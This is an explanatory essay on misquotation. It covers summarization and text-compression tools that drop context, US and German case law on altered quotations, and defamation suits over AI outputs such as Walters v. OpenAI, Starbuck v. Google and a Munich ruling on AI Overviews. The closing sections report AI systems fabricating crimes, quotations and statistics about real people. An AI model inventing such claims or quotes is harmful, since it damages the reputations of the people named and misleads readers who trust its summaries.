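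| Incomplete coreference | 15.4% | The summary opens with "That's why", and the reason is missing |
| Incorrect discourse | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash" |
| Incomplete discourse | 10.7% | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" |
| Other misleading information | 4.9% | A summary of a different article could make readers think that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest |

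The incomplete kinds are the most common, and they usually leave readers confused instead of misinformed. Both they and the misleading selections pass an entailment test, because the source supports what the summary contains. Partly for this reason, most of the automatic scores the researchers tried were poor at detecting the problems.

A system that copied the first three sentences of an article, which usually belong together, had the fewest problems. Two systems that chose text for its overlap with a human-written summary, often from the middle of the article, had the most. These systems could choose the right words but omit the text that explained them.

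The same thing could easily happen to the council leader. Her "Nobody here wants that" refers to closing the library. If she had said earlier in the interview that the government might renew the grant, and a summary put that sentence just before the quote, she would appear to oppose the grant.

The 30.3% is now mainly of historical interest, because the systems were much older than current language models and no one appears to have repeated the study with newer ones. But tools that shorten a long text before passing it to a model, usually to save money, still separate sentences from their explanations. These tools score each piece of the text for importance and keep the highest-scoring pieces. *Relevant but Incomplete* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 184 questions that required two linked facts, keeping 30% of the text. All six tools kept the answer but dropped the sentence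 needed to interpret it at rates of 32% to 60%.

Hu and colleagues also prove that scoring pieces separately cannot guarantee that a sentence and its explanation stay together. Suppose a tool may keep two of three equally long sentences from Price's sermon. It scores the line about the mansion 0.9, a remark about generosity 0.6, and the sentence introducing the imaginary man 0.2. It keeps the first two and drops the third, repeating ABC's mistake. Any model that summarizes the result will present the mansion as Price's own, because it cannot detect the error from the text it receives.

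More capable models do not fully make up for the missing text. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 was 8.8 percentage points less accurate with the shortened texts than with texts that kept both necessary passages. In another test, the researchers restored the missing paragraph and removed less useful ones to keep the length the same. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then became 29 to 34 percentage points more accurate on the affected questions. This test is close to the restoration criterion, with a language model as the reader. However, the questions were about facts, so the results do not show how often shortening a text distorts what a speaker said.

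### When reasonable readers disagree

Suppose a summary quotes the council leader's whole first sentence, including the condition and the word "may", but leaves out "I think we'll find the money". A reader who takes the missing remark as a forecast would change their mind on seeing it, from thinking that she fears a closure to thinking that she expects to avoid one, but a reader who has heard many politicians offer similar reassurance might not. Both readers are reasonable, so the criterion gives no clear answer.

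Disagreements like this are common even among trained annotators. In the study by Zhang, Wan and Bansal, at least one annotator considered 149 summaries misleading for reasons other than broken references or connections, but both agreed on only 79. In the other 70 cases, the annotator who had seen no problem looked again after reading their partner's answer and still saw no problem.

The *Panorama* case would be harder to judge without the splice. If the programme had broadcast only the passage about fighting, it would still have left out Trump's statement that the crowd would march "to peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard". Turley criticizes the media for routinely cutting those words. A viewer who believes Trump wanted a riot might dismiss them as cover, while another might decide that "fight" was only a figure of speech. People who disagree about what Trump meant will also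 disagree about whether the omission matters.

In the council leader's case, the doubt is easy to resolve because version A covers the disputed remark with "but expected to find the money". If an editor with twelve seconds of airtime has no room for the extra sentence, they can choose a different passage.

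## When the law treats a quotation as false

In the United States, a misquoted person can win a libel suit only if the misquotation changes the meaning of what they said in a way that damages their reputation. In Germany, they can also rely on a right to their own words, which a false quotation can violate even if it doesn't harm their reputation. The leading American case is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), whose test the appeals court later applied in a case about a quotation from Frederick Price's sermon. The main German rules come from two decisions that the Constitutional Court issued on the same day in June 1980.

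### Masson and the tapes

Jeffrey Masson, a Sanskrit scholar who had retrained as a psychoanalyst, became projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives in 1980. He grew disillusioned with Freudian psychology, and the Archives' board dismissed him after he presented his own theories in a 1981 lecture. The journalist Janet Malcolm then interviewed him for The New Yorker and taped more than 40 hours of conversation. Her two-part article, published in December 1983 and as a book in 1984, contains long passages in quotation marks attributed to Masson. A Boston Globe reviewer thought he came across as a "grandiose egotist" and pointed out that this impression came from his own words, since Malcolm never called him that.

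Masson called the book distorted. Malcolm answered that he had said everything she quoted "almost word for word", and that "almost" covered only corrections of syntax. After he sued, many of the passages he had challenged turned out to have close equivalents on the tapes, and those passages dropped out of the case. The printed wording of the remaining six was not on the tapes. Malcolm said she had not recorded every conversation, and had typed up her notes of the others and thrown away the originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes.

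The U.S. Supreme Court compared all six passages with the transcripts. The table shows three of them.

| What Malcolm printed | What Masson said on tape | Could a jury find a material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| "I was like an intellectual gigolo" | Senior analysts liked him in private but thought him "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" to be seen with | Yes |
| He took Moussaieff as his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was "a return to the roots" | No |
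| He added a remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis to a paper, and "I don't know why I put it in" | "I really do believe psychoanalysis is entirely sterile" | Yes |

In both versions of the first pair, Masson's colleagues enjoy his company but keep him out of sight. On the tape they hide him because of his low rank, whereas "intellectual gigolo" suggests a man who gives up his intellectual integrity for money or some other gain. On the most natural reading, Masson was reporting what Anna Freud and Kurt Eissler, the head of the Archives, thought of him. The appeals court had considered the quotation harmless for that reason. The justices replied that a person who admits that respected colleagues think so little of him could be hurt at least as much as if he held that opinion himself.

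The Court was fairly lenient on the second pair. Masson had explained at length that his grandfather, while in France, changed the family's name from Moussaieff to hide that he was Jewish. Masson took the old name back, then moved it to the middle when his wife objected that nobody could pronounce it. Malcolm's version, "It sounded better," makes the choice seem a matter of taste. The justices thought it still conveyed the gist, that he had taken his abandoned family name as a middle name, though a reader who cared why he did it might disagree.

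The dispute over another of the six passages was largely about a cut. Eissler had urged Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal. In the book, Eissler says that silence is the honourable thing, and Masson comments, "Well, he had the wrong man." On the tape, Eissler also promised that Masson would "save face" and hinted that the Archives might take him back. Without those inducements, Masson seems to be boasting that he has no honour, rather than saying that he refused to be bought off. The trial court had treated the cut as an editor's choice that judges should not second-guess, but the Supreme Court held that a jury could find the shortened passage materially false.

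### Why grammar was the wrong place to draw the line

Masson proposed a rule that let writers correct grammar and syntax but treated a published quotation as a knowing falsehood if they knowingly included any other words the speaker had not used. Seven of the nine justices rejected it. They reasoned that an interviewer working from notes has to reconstruct sentences and knows that some of the words will be wrong. Even with a tape, the writer has to add punctuation and make rambling speech intelligible. The justices also could think of no way for a jury to separate cleaning up from other changes except by asking what the words mean to a reasonable reader.

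The majority also reasoned that libel law exists to compensate people for damage to their reputation, and that a change that leaves the meaning alone does no such damage. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore held that deliberately altering a quotation amounts to knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". This adapts the ordinary libel test for any inaccuracy, under which a statement is false only if it would have "a different effect on the mind of the reader" from the truth.

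In this test, meaning includes what a person reveals by the way they say something, or by saying it at all. The Court needed this broad sense because a false quotation can injure someone in two ways. It can attribute an untrue fact to them, as when a newspaper invents an official's confession to a crime he did not commit. It can also make them appear to have a trait or attitude they do not have, whether or not the quoted words are true. The Court's example of the second was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had invented the remark, it could have harmed Lennon even if the Beatles really were more popular.

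Masson's supposed boast that colleagues would soon call him "the greatest analyst who ever lived" after Freud belongs to this second kind. The line makes him look absurd whether or not it is true. Parts of the passage were close to what he had said. The tape includes "analysis stands or falls with me now", and when Malcolm told him that this was grandiose, he answered that it was about his discoveries and not about him. The printed passage kept that sentence, omitted his answer, and quoted him as predicting that analysts would crawl and beg. The justices found nothing on the tapes with the same substance or arrogance.

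They also explained why a damaging quotation persuades readers more than a critic's opinion does. People rarely speak badly of themselves without good reason, so readers believe a quotation in which someone seems to do so.

A public figure, as both sides agreed Masson was, has to prove actual malice as well as falsity, and by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the writer knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. Carelessness is not enough, and spite is irrelevant. The Court thought a jury could find that Malcolm had acted with actual malice, because she had the tapes and no pressing deadline, and had told The New Yorker's editor that all the quotations came from the recordings.

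### Interpretation inside and outside the marks

The lower courts had also held that the First Amendment protected some of the printed quotations, even if Masson had not spoken those words, because they were a "rational interpretation" of what he had said. They took the phrase from cases including *Time v. Pape*, in which a magazine had summarized an official report.

*Justice*, a 1961 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, dealt partly with police brutality. It summarized a lawsuit by James Monroe, a Black resident of Chicago. According to his complaint, thirteen police officers led by Frank Pape had broken into his family's apartment before six in the morning, made him and his wife stand naked in the living room, and hit several of their children. The Commission presented these claims as allegations from the complaint. Time quoted the account but attributed it to *Justice*, without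 mentioning a complaint. The magazine also told readers that field agents had carefully investigated the report's facts.

Pape sued for libel. Time's writer and researcher admitted knowing that the article left out the word "alleged", but insisted that the omission did not change the report's real meaning. In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because the Commission had been so unclear. The Commission had introduced Monroe's story as one of 11 "typical cases of police brutality" and used those cases as the only evidence for its recommendations, yet it also wrote that it had not determined conclusively who was telling the truth. The justices said the document "bristled with ambiguities". Time had chosen one rational reading of it, and even if that reading was mistaken, choosing it was not enough to show actual malice.

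The opinion describes the summarizer's difficulty well. The justices observed that much of the news is about what people said rather than what they did, and that any departure from full quotation, with all the source's qualifications, requires a writer to make choices. They did not hold that Time had summarized the report accurately, and they warned reporters not to take the decision to mean that the word "alleged" was superfluous. Justice John Harlan dissented because he thought a jury should decide whether the omission showed malice.

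In January 1963, a little over a year after Time's article, a court ordered Pape to pay Monroe $8,000 after a jury found against him. That verdict supports Monroe's account of the raid but cannot show what the Commission meant to say in 1961.

In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to Malcolm's quotations. An author who describes an ambiguous source in their own words has to interpret it, and readers can see that. Quotation marks, at least in a work that presents itself as factual, indicate that the words are the speaker's and not the author's interpretation. If courts protected rational interpretations inside quotation marks, journalists could, without fear of liability, quote people as saying things they never said, and readers could not tell the speaker's words from the author's. The Court also expected that people in the news would become warier of talking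 to the press.

This distinction fits the facts of *Pape* less neatly than the opinion suggests, because Time had also used quotation marks. But the words inside them were the Commission's. Time had interpreted whether the Commission vouched for those words, and it expressed that interpretation in its own prose, with "says *Justice*", whereas Malcolm's alleged inventions were inside the quotation marks.

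The Court recognized that readers would not take some quotations literally. For example, a television critic had printed an imaginary conversation between a station executive and a producer, and a California court held that no reasonable reader would believe it had taken place. Readers might also not take quotations literally in a docudrama, or in a memoir that admits to recreating conversations.

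### What the juries decided

The justices had decided only that five of the six passages should go to a jury, and the case was eventually tried before two juries. According to The News Media & The Law's *Can I quote you on that?* (2010), the first jury found that Malcolm had fabricated all five quotations and libelled Masson with two of them, but could not agree on damages. The judge ordered a new trial. The second jury found only two of the five quotations false and only one defamatory, and decided that Malcolm had not acted with actual malice. Masson received nothing after eleven years of litigation. The appeals court affirmed the judgment and barred him from reopening these issues against The New Yorker, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

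The two juries may have reached different verdicts because "material change in meaning" is too vague for jurors to apply consistently. But they also had to decide whether the unrecorded conversations had taken place, and they may have disagreed about that instead. The outcome is clearer evidence of how much a public figure has to prove, since Masson lost despite having 40 hours of recordings and a favourable Supreme Court ruling.

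### Böll and the duty to mark an interpretation

German courts approach misquotation through the constitution. They have derived a general right of personality from its guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality, and this general right includes a right to one's own words. In a note on a later case, the law professor Georgios Gounalakis explains that the right to one's own words protects people both from having words they never spoke attributed to them and from distorted accounts of what they did say. The Constitutional Court dealt with each problem in a separate decision on 3 June 1980.

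The decision about distortion concerned the novelist Heinrich Böll. In November 1974 terrorists murdered the president of the Berlin Court of Appeal. After the television news covered the funeral, the commentator Matthias Walden accused intellectuals and politicians of preparing the ground for such violence, but named only Böll. Walden said Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen in it only "residues of rotting power, defended with ratlike rage", and had accused it of pursuing terrorists "in a merciless hunt".

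The line about rotting power came from a speech mainly about the role of art in society. The accusation about a hunt came from a 1972 *Der Spiegel* article aimed mainly at parts of the press. According to Universität Freiburg's *Konrad Hesse*, a profile of one of the judges, Böll had argued in that article for treating the terrorists humanely and had never expressed himself as Walden claimed.

Böll sued for 100,000 marks and won 40,000 on appeal, but in 1978 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned the award. Its reasoning was close to the rational interpretation defence that Malcolm would later try. A quotation counted as accurate if it followed a reading that an average listener could defend, and a speaker who had been ambiguous had to live with the consequences. The judges conceded that Böll had never called the state a dungheap, but thought this added nothing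 to the effect of the other two quotations. (The appeals court in Masson's case similarly argued that one more unflattering quotation could hardly hurt him, and the Supreme Court replied that the First Amendment did not require such a rule.)

The German Federal Constitutional Court set this ruling aside in its 1980 *Böll* decision. It held that freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation, because false information cannot help the public form sound opinions. It also held that a critic who picks one reading of an ambiguous statement must make clear that it is an interpretation, even if an average listener could defend that reading.

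Both conclusions depend on the difference between opinion and fact. If Walden had said he considered Böll an enemy of the state, viewers could have weighed that as one man's view. A quotation is a claim of fact, and the German judges called it a particularly sharp weapon because the person under attack seems to testify against himself. The American justices made the same point about self-condemning quotations eleven years later. The German judges added that the average-listener test would largely let other people decide what Böll had said.

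The Constitutional Court left Walden free to hold and broadcast his opinion of Böll. He could have told viewers, for example, that he saw the speech as an attack on the state. That would have been a statement of opinion, which freedom of speech protects much more broadly than a statement of fact. The case then went back to the Federal Court of Justice, which still had to consider whether the violation was serious enough to justify damages.

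### Eppler and words never spoken

Erhard Eppler led the Social Democrats in Baden-Württemberg. For the 1976 state election, the rival Christian Democrats gave their speakers a model speech claiming that Eppler and another politician wanted to test how much strain the economy could take. Eppler denied ever saying this, literally or in spirit. The idea is not shameful, and the lower court had held that attributing it to him was not defamatory. An American libel suit would probably have failed for that reason alone.

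The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980) goes further, holding that falsely attributing a statement to someone can violate their right of personality even without dishonouring them, if it impairs what the judges called their self-defined social image. People may generally decide for themselves how to appear in public, including which statements to make. A court therefore may not reason that a remark sounds like something the politician in the case would say, because it would be replacing his picture of himself with its own.

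Eppler still lost. The lower court could not establish whether he had made the remark, and the burden of proof was on him. It is hard to prove that you never said something, but the judges thought the burden fair because the other side has to specify when, how and to whom the plaintiff supposedly made the statement, which gives the plaintiff something definite to refute. The Christian Democrats had provided those details.

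### Eva Herman and the newspaper's paraphrase

Neither 1980 decision settled how the rules apply to a newspaper that paraphrases a confusing speaker. Eva Herman, a former presenter of Germany's main television news, held a press conference in September 2007 about her book on saving the family. She said Germans had to value the image of the mother again, which had unfortunately been abolished "with National Socialism" and the student movement of 1968 that followed.

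In her next sentence she started to say that the 1968 movement had swept away practically all of the country's values. She broke off to call the period cruel and to describe a "completely unhinged, highly dangerous politician" who had led the Germans to ruin. She then added, with a "but", that there was also what was good, namely values, children, mothers, families and solidarity, and that it had been abolished.

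The next day the *Hamburger Abendblatt* reported, in indirect speech, that she had made a detour to the Third Reich and said that much there had been very bad, for example Adolf Hitler, but some things had been very good, for example the appreciation of mothers. Herman sued. Two courts in Cologne found her statement ambiguous, since she could also have meant that the Nazis had destroyed an older respect for mothers. They held that the newspaper should therefore have marked its reading as its own interpretation. The second court awarded her €25,000 and ordered a correction.

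The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) reversed this in its *Urteil vom 21.06.2011* (2011). It agreed that a paraphrase can violate the right to one's own words just as a misquotation can, and that a writer must mark an interpretation of an ambiguous remark as an interpretation. But it held that a quotation must be judged against what the speaker expressed, based on their choice of words, the context of their thoughts and the concern they made recognizable. It is not enough that an average reader could defensibly understand the remark the same way the writer did.

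But the judges held that, by that measure, Herman's remark had only one possible meaning and the newspaper had reported it correctly. Her "but" contrasted the cruel time with what had been good in it. If the Nazis had already abolished the good things, the 1968 movement would have had nothing left to abolish.

The second argument depends on Herman being consistent. She had just said that the image of the mother disappeared with National Socialism, and people speaking off the cuff sometimes contradict themselves. The newspaper's reading is more natural, but the Cologne courts' alternative was more plausible than the ruling makes it sound.

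The Constitutional Court declined to take up Herman's complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Nichtannahmebeschluss*, 2012). The judges did not need to decide whether her remark was ambiguous, because they thought the article had marked its interpretation as such. The article was labeled "a matter of opinion", had a smug tone throughout, and ended by thanking God that the event was over. It also had her blaming the 1968 movement for a "social salad", an expression she had not used. Readers could tell they were reading a shortened and sharpened summary, so Herman had to put up with it.

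### Versions B, D and E in court

All these cases concern human authors, so to apply them to the council leader, suppose a local reporter with a recording of the interview wrote versions B, D and E. This leaves aside the question of whose knowledge and care would count if software had produced the words.

| Version | United States: does a changed meaning harm her reputation? | Germany: does it misreport her and impair the image she has chosen? |
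|---|---|---|
| B: She said the library will close next year. | The meaning changed, but harm is doubtful | Probably yes |
| D: "We might have to shut the library next year if the grant is not renewed." | No, because the meaning did not materially change | Probably not |
| E: "The library is finished." | The meaning changed, and harm is arguable | Probably yes |

Version B changes her meaning under either test, because it turns a conditional risk into a certainty. Under American law the reporter could not rely on *Time v. Pape*, since "if" and "may" left no ambiguity on this point. But council leaders often announce closures without disgrace, so she would struggle to show that B made people think less of her. German law would not require her to show that. She could say that she had presented herself as trying to keep the library open, and that B portrays her as giving it up. The reporter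 could still write, as an opinion, that she was preparing the town for a closure.

Version D breaks the news agencies' rules but should be legally acceptable in both countries. Replacing "close" with "shut" and "may" with "might" would hardly affect what a reader thinks of her. The German result is a little less certain, because the Böll decision says in general terms that misquotation is not protected, and none of the German cases here was decided on a harmless change of wording. Still, the right protects people from misreporting that damages their private sphere or their social image, and D damages neither.

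E attributes words to her that she never spoke, with a finality she did not express. The quotation marks rule out a defence of rational interpretation. In an American court, her best argument would be that the line makes her sound flippant about a library people care about, which is the Lennon kind of injury. Even if a jury agreed, she would have to prove actual malice because she is an elected politician. In Germany, the Eppler decision covers E directly, and the recording would give her the proof that Eppler lacked.

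American and German law differ most when a quotation gives the speaker a respectable opinion that she does not hold. Suppose the reporter quoted her as saying "People should pay to join the library," a view many decent councillors hold. Lee Levine, a media lawyer who helped write a brief on Malcolm's behalf, summarized the American test in The News Media & The Law: the changed quotation must reflect poorly on the speaker when the real one would not have. This quotation does not reflect poorly on her, so she would have no libel case. If she had campaigned for free libraries all her life, a German court would probably find that the quotation violated her right to her own words.

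### Objections to the two tests

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, rejected the material-change test in a partial dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court ruling in *Masson*. He reasoned that a writer who uses quotation marks asserts that the person spoke those words. The Court had to assume that Malcolm knew Masson had not, and White considered that a knowing falsehood by any definition. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." He argued that writers working from notes can leave out the quotation marks if they cannot remember the exact words, and that those with a tape don't have this difficulty. He also objected that judges would now measure changes of meaning themselves, when they should ask only whether a jury could find the misquotation libelous.

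White disagreed with the majority less than it sounds, as his examples show. He would have let the judge dismiss the case if Malcolm had falsely quoted Masson as saying that he wore contact lenses, or if she had printed "my parents" when Masson had said that his mother spoiled him. White would reject claims over harmless misquotations because the quotations are not defamatory, while the majority would reject them because the quotations are not false. The two approaches gave different results for only one of the six passages, "it sounded better".

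White's account of what quotation marks assert is better than the majority's, but the majority is more convincing about the purpose of a libel suit. Neither approach would help someone who is given an invented quotation that doesn't harm their reputation, like Eppler's or the one about library fees.

The main objection to the German rule is that it burdens critics. The Federal Court of Justice raised it when ruling against Böll in 1978. The court argued that someone who speaks ambiguously exposes himself to misunderstanding, and that making the critic bear all of that risk would restrict freedom of opinion. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that Walden could have marked his interpretation as such without effort or delay, and that his viewers would have been better informed. It distinguished quotation from other reporting, where deadlines and the difficulty of checking facts can excuse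 mistakes.

This is a good answer when the critic knows that the statement is ambiguous. The Herman case is harder. Two courts thought her words had more than one meaning, another thought they could have only one, and the Constitutional Court found it unnecessary to decide the question. The reporter had to interpret her words overnight. A cautious reporter could mark every paraphrase as an interpretation, but readers would soon stop noticing the warnings.

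Under these decisions, the speaker's self-image helps to determine whether a false attribution harms them, but the court decides what they said, from their words and the context. A right based on a "self-defined" image therefore doesn't let speakers veto accurate reports they dislike. Herman insisted that the newspaper had misreported her, but the court disagreed, and she lost.

In 2012 the Bundesverfassungsgericht eased the requirement for critics by accepting a mocking tone as a sufficient sign of interpretation. This is a little perverse, because only a sober article then has to state that it is interpreting. Council minutes and most summaries that people ask language models to write are supposed to be sober. If the council leader's remark had been as tangled as Herman's, a neutral summary would have needed a phrase such as "she appeared to mean".

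## Who is liable when a model misquotes someone

To win a defamation claim in the United States, a misquoted person must prove that the defendant published a false statement about them to someone else, that it damaged their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. If a reporter invented the quotation, a court can ask what the reporter knew and how carefully they worked, but a quotation invented by a language model may reach the public before any person has read it.

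Courts have started to apply these elements to AI systems, but mostly in cases about invented crimes and frauds. None of the rulings below depended on an altered quotation. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages over a chatbot's statements, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

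Version E, "The library is finished", would do the council leader little harm. Suppose instead that an AI assistant, given her interview, quotes her as saying "We hid the library's losses from voters", when she said nothing like it.

### Whose words they are

Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled on 28 May 2026 that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are Google's own statements. The case began when Google's search box suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to people who typed in the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search opened with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It linked the publisher and a subsidiary to unrelated companies and accused them of luring customers into subscription traps. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about another company, mentioned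 neither of them.

Under German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer, which has to act once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, explains that a German court instead held Google liable as a direct interferer because the overview had its own wording and structure, including advice on what victims should do, and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The court also reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms, and that Google could have compared the text with the pages it was based on. It added that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over the invented claims.

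Besides the invented claims, the court held Google responsible for accusations that may have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reformulated them. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) objects that nobody can guarantee correct AI answers, so companies might withdraw such services from countries that follow the Munich ruling. Google made a similar argument at the hearing, but the judges found that it had offered no evidence that liability would make AI in search engines impossible.

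The decision is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal, but no appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Four days after the Munich decision, a regional court in Berlin described AI Overviews differently. A perfume company had asked the court, LG Berlin II (2026), to stop Google from naming the company's brands in AI answers that listed cheap imitations. The court refused, reasoning that an attentive user recognizes an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. It also found that Google does not steer the content of the summaries, which depends on what other people have published.

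The two courts applied different laws. The Berlin case was about whether Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication, and the company's complaint did not depend on whether the answers misreported their sources. But the courts' accounts of what an ordinary user understands conflict, and a higher court may have to choose between them.

In the United States, this dispute concerns Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people there can't sue a search engine over a libel on a page it lists. The law does not protect a service from liability for information it helped to create or develop.

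Suppose a blogger falsely wrote that a council leader had admitted hiding losses. Section 230 protects a search engine that displays the blogger's sentence with a link. If an AI assistant summarizes the post in new words, its developer can argue that the blogger supplied the falsehood and the model only shortened it. The council leader's lawyers can reply that the model composed the sentence. If no page contained the accusation, the developer can't attribute it to another author.

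Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Their argument is convincing for claims a model invents but less certain when a model faithfully summarizes a false article. None of the American rulings described here decides the question.

Responsibility for a misquotation is easier to assign than responsibility for most errors. If the source contains different words, the model introduced the false part of the quotation, so the model's maker has a weak defense under Section 230 and under the Munich court's reasoning. This does not apply when the model accurately copies someone else's misquotation.

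### Warnings and readers

The American case closest to a misquotation is *Walters v. OpenAI*, because it concerned a false summary of a document. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the journalist's link. After further requests, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The real complaint contained no such accusation. The journalist did not publish the summary, but Walters sued OpenAI.

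Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that she noted ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be inaccurate. The journalist admitted that he had not believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

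The ruling does not establish that a disclaimer alone is enough to avoid liability. The reader in this case had seen the warnings, watched ChatGPT fail to open the document, and was sceptical anyway. Someone who glances at a summary above their search results has far less reason to doubt it.

Google relied on *Walters* when the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware. His suit alleges that Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted several women and had shot a man in the leg. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the decision does not establish that any of the allegations are true.

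Adams declined to give Google's disclaimers any weight yet, because she had no evidence of what they said or which users had seen them. She also pointed out that Delaware law doesn't require the person who received a defamatory statement to have believed it.

In a case about Google's AI Overviews, the Munich court rejected a similar defence. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the overview was complete in itself and contained no indication that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. After the ruling, a Google spokesperson told DW that the vast majority of AI Overviews were accurate. That claim gives users a reason to trust the overviews, which fits awkwardly with Google's defence.

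A general disclaimer seems a particularly weak defense when the output contains a quotation. "AI can make mistakes" warns readers that a speaker's claims might be wrong or that the summary might misrepresent them. But a reader who sees quotation marks next to a link to an interview will probably assume that the quoted words were copied from it. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

### The other parts of the claim

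To be liable, a company must also have published the statement to someone other than the plaintiff. This rule is sensible, because if only the council leader sees the invented quotation, it cannot lower anyone else's opinion of her. According to Mind Matters (2025), Google argued that Starbuck had "elicited" at least some of the answers himself, which would rule out a claim over them. The article mocks this argument as blaming the user for asking the wrong question.

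Starbuck replied that other people had seen false statements too. Two of them had approached him about what they had read, and a response he got from Google's AI included the claim that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted this as enough for now. The figure may well be another invention, since a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to a count of other people's conversations, but Google should be able to check it against its own records.

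The statement must be about the plaintiff. This is usually obvious for a quotation, which names a speaker, but a fabricated quote can also be about someone else. Starbuck wrote in a post reproduced in Legal Insurrection's *Conservative Journalist Accuses Google of Defamation, Rigging AI to Boost Lies* (2025) that Google's AI had invented statements by Donald Trump, Elon Musk and JD Vance denouncing him over sexual assaults. These could injure Starbuck by accusing him, and could injure the supposed speakers by making them seem to spread lies. They are the closest these cases come to fabricated quotes, but they are not among the 22 statements the judge listed.

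Parties in the AI cases have argued little about falsity so far, because those cases concern wholly invented facts. Google did not contend that its statements about Starbuck were true. An altered quote would raise the harder question from *Masson* of whether the alteration materially changed the meaning. A recording of the interview would settle that question for the line about hidden losses.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, mainly over damage to its reputation. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The attorney general had sued other solar companies but not Wolf River. The case should test financial harm more clearly than Starbuck's, in which Adams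 accepted allegations of emotional distress.

Google moved the Wolf River case to federal court, where a judge scheduled a pretrial conference for 23 July 2025, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). No ruling on Google's liability appears to have followed.

### Actual malice without beliefs

As an elected politician, the council leader would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the quotation was false or seriously doubted it. When the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff has to show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, so a court does not need to decide whether a model can believe anything. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* sets out the defence that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so cannot involve actual malice, but people choose to release a system and to keep it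 running after complaints.

In *Walters*, OpenAI's general knowledge that models sometimes invent things was not enough to prove actual malice. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool despite knowing that it hallucinated. Judge Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that this particular answer would probably be false. Mealey's reports in *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) that she ruled Walters could not prove actual malice even if a reader had taken the answer as fact.

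This reading of the rule is reasonable. Every newspaper knows that some of its articles contain errors, and that knowledge does not make each error deliberate. But the comparison is weaker if a company knows that a particular feature, such as a box of "key quotes", fabricates quotes at a high rate.

Starbuck has a stronger argument, because he says he warned Google. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee who corresponded with him later wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first statement he is suing over dates from 14 August.

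Adams had not seen the letters but thought they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them. If so, those people may have let the system keep producing statements they knew were false. That would be actual malice in the ordinary sense, and emails and testimony could prove it.

A complaint may be better evidence of what an AI company knew than of what a newspaper knew. A newspaper usually receives a complaint after it has printed the article, too late to affect what the writer knew at the time. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so the company can learn of a problem with one answer before the chatbot gives the next. However, the next answer may contain a different invention. If the council leader reports the line about hidden losses and the assistant then quotes her as admitting to bribery, the company knew that the system had misquoted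 her but not that it would produce this accusation. No court has decided whether that knowledge is enough, though Adams did allow Starbuck's complaints about Bard to count as some evidence about Google's newer system.

Starbuck also argues that Google designed its AI to defame him. His evidence is the AI's own output, which described the system as having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the theory sensational but would not dismiss it before discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. She thought the system might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) singles out this use of a chatbot's statements against its maker.

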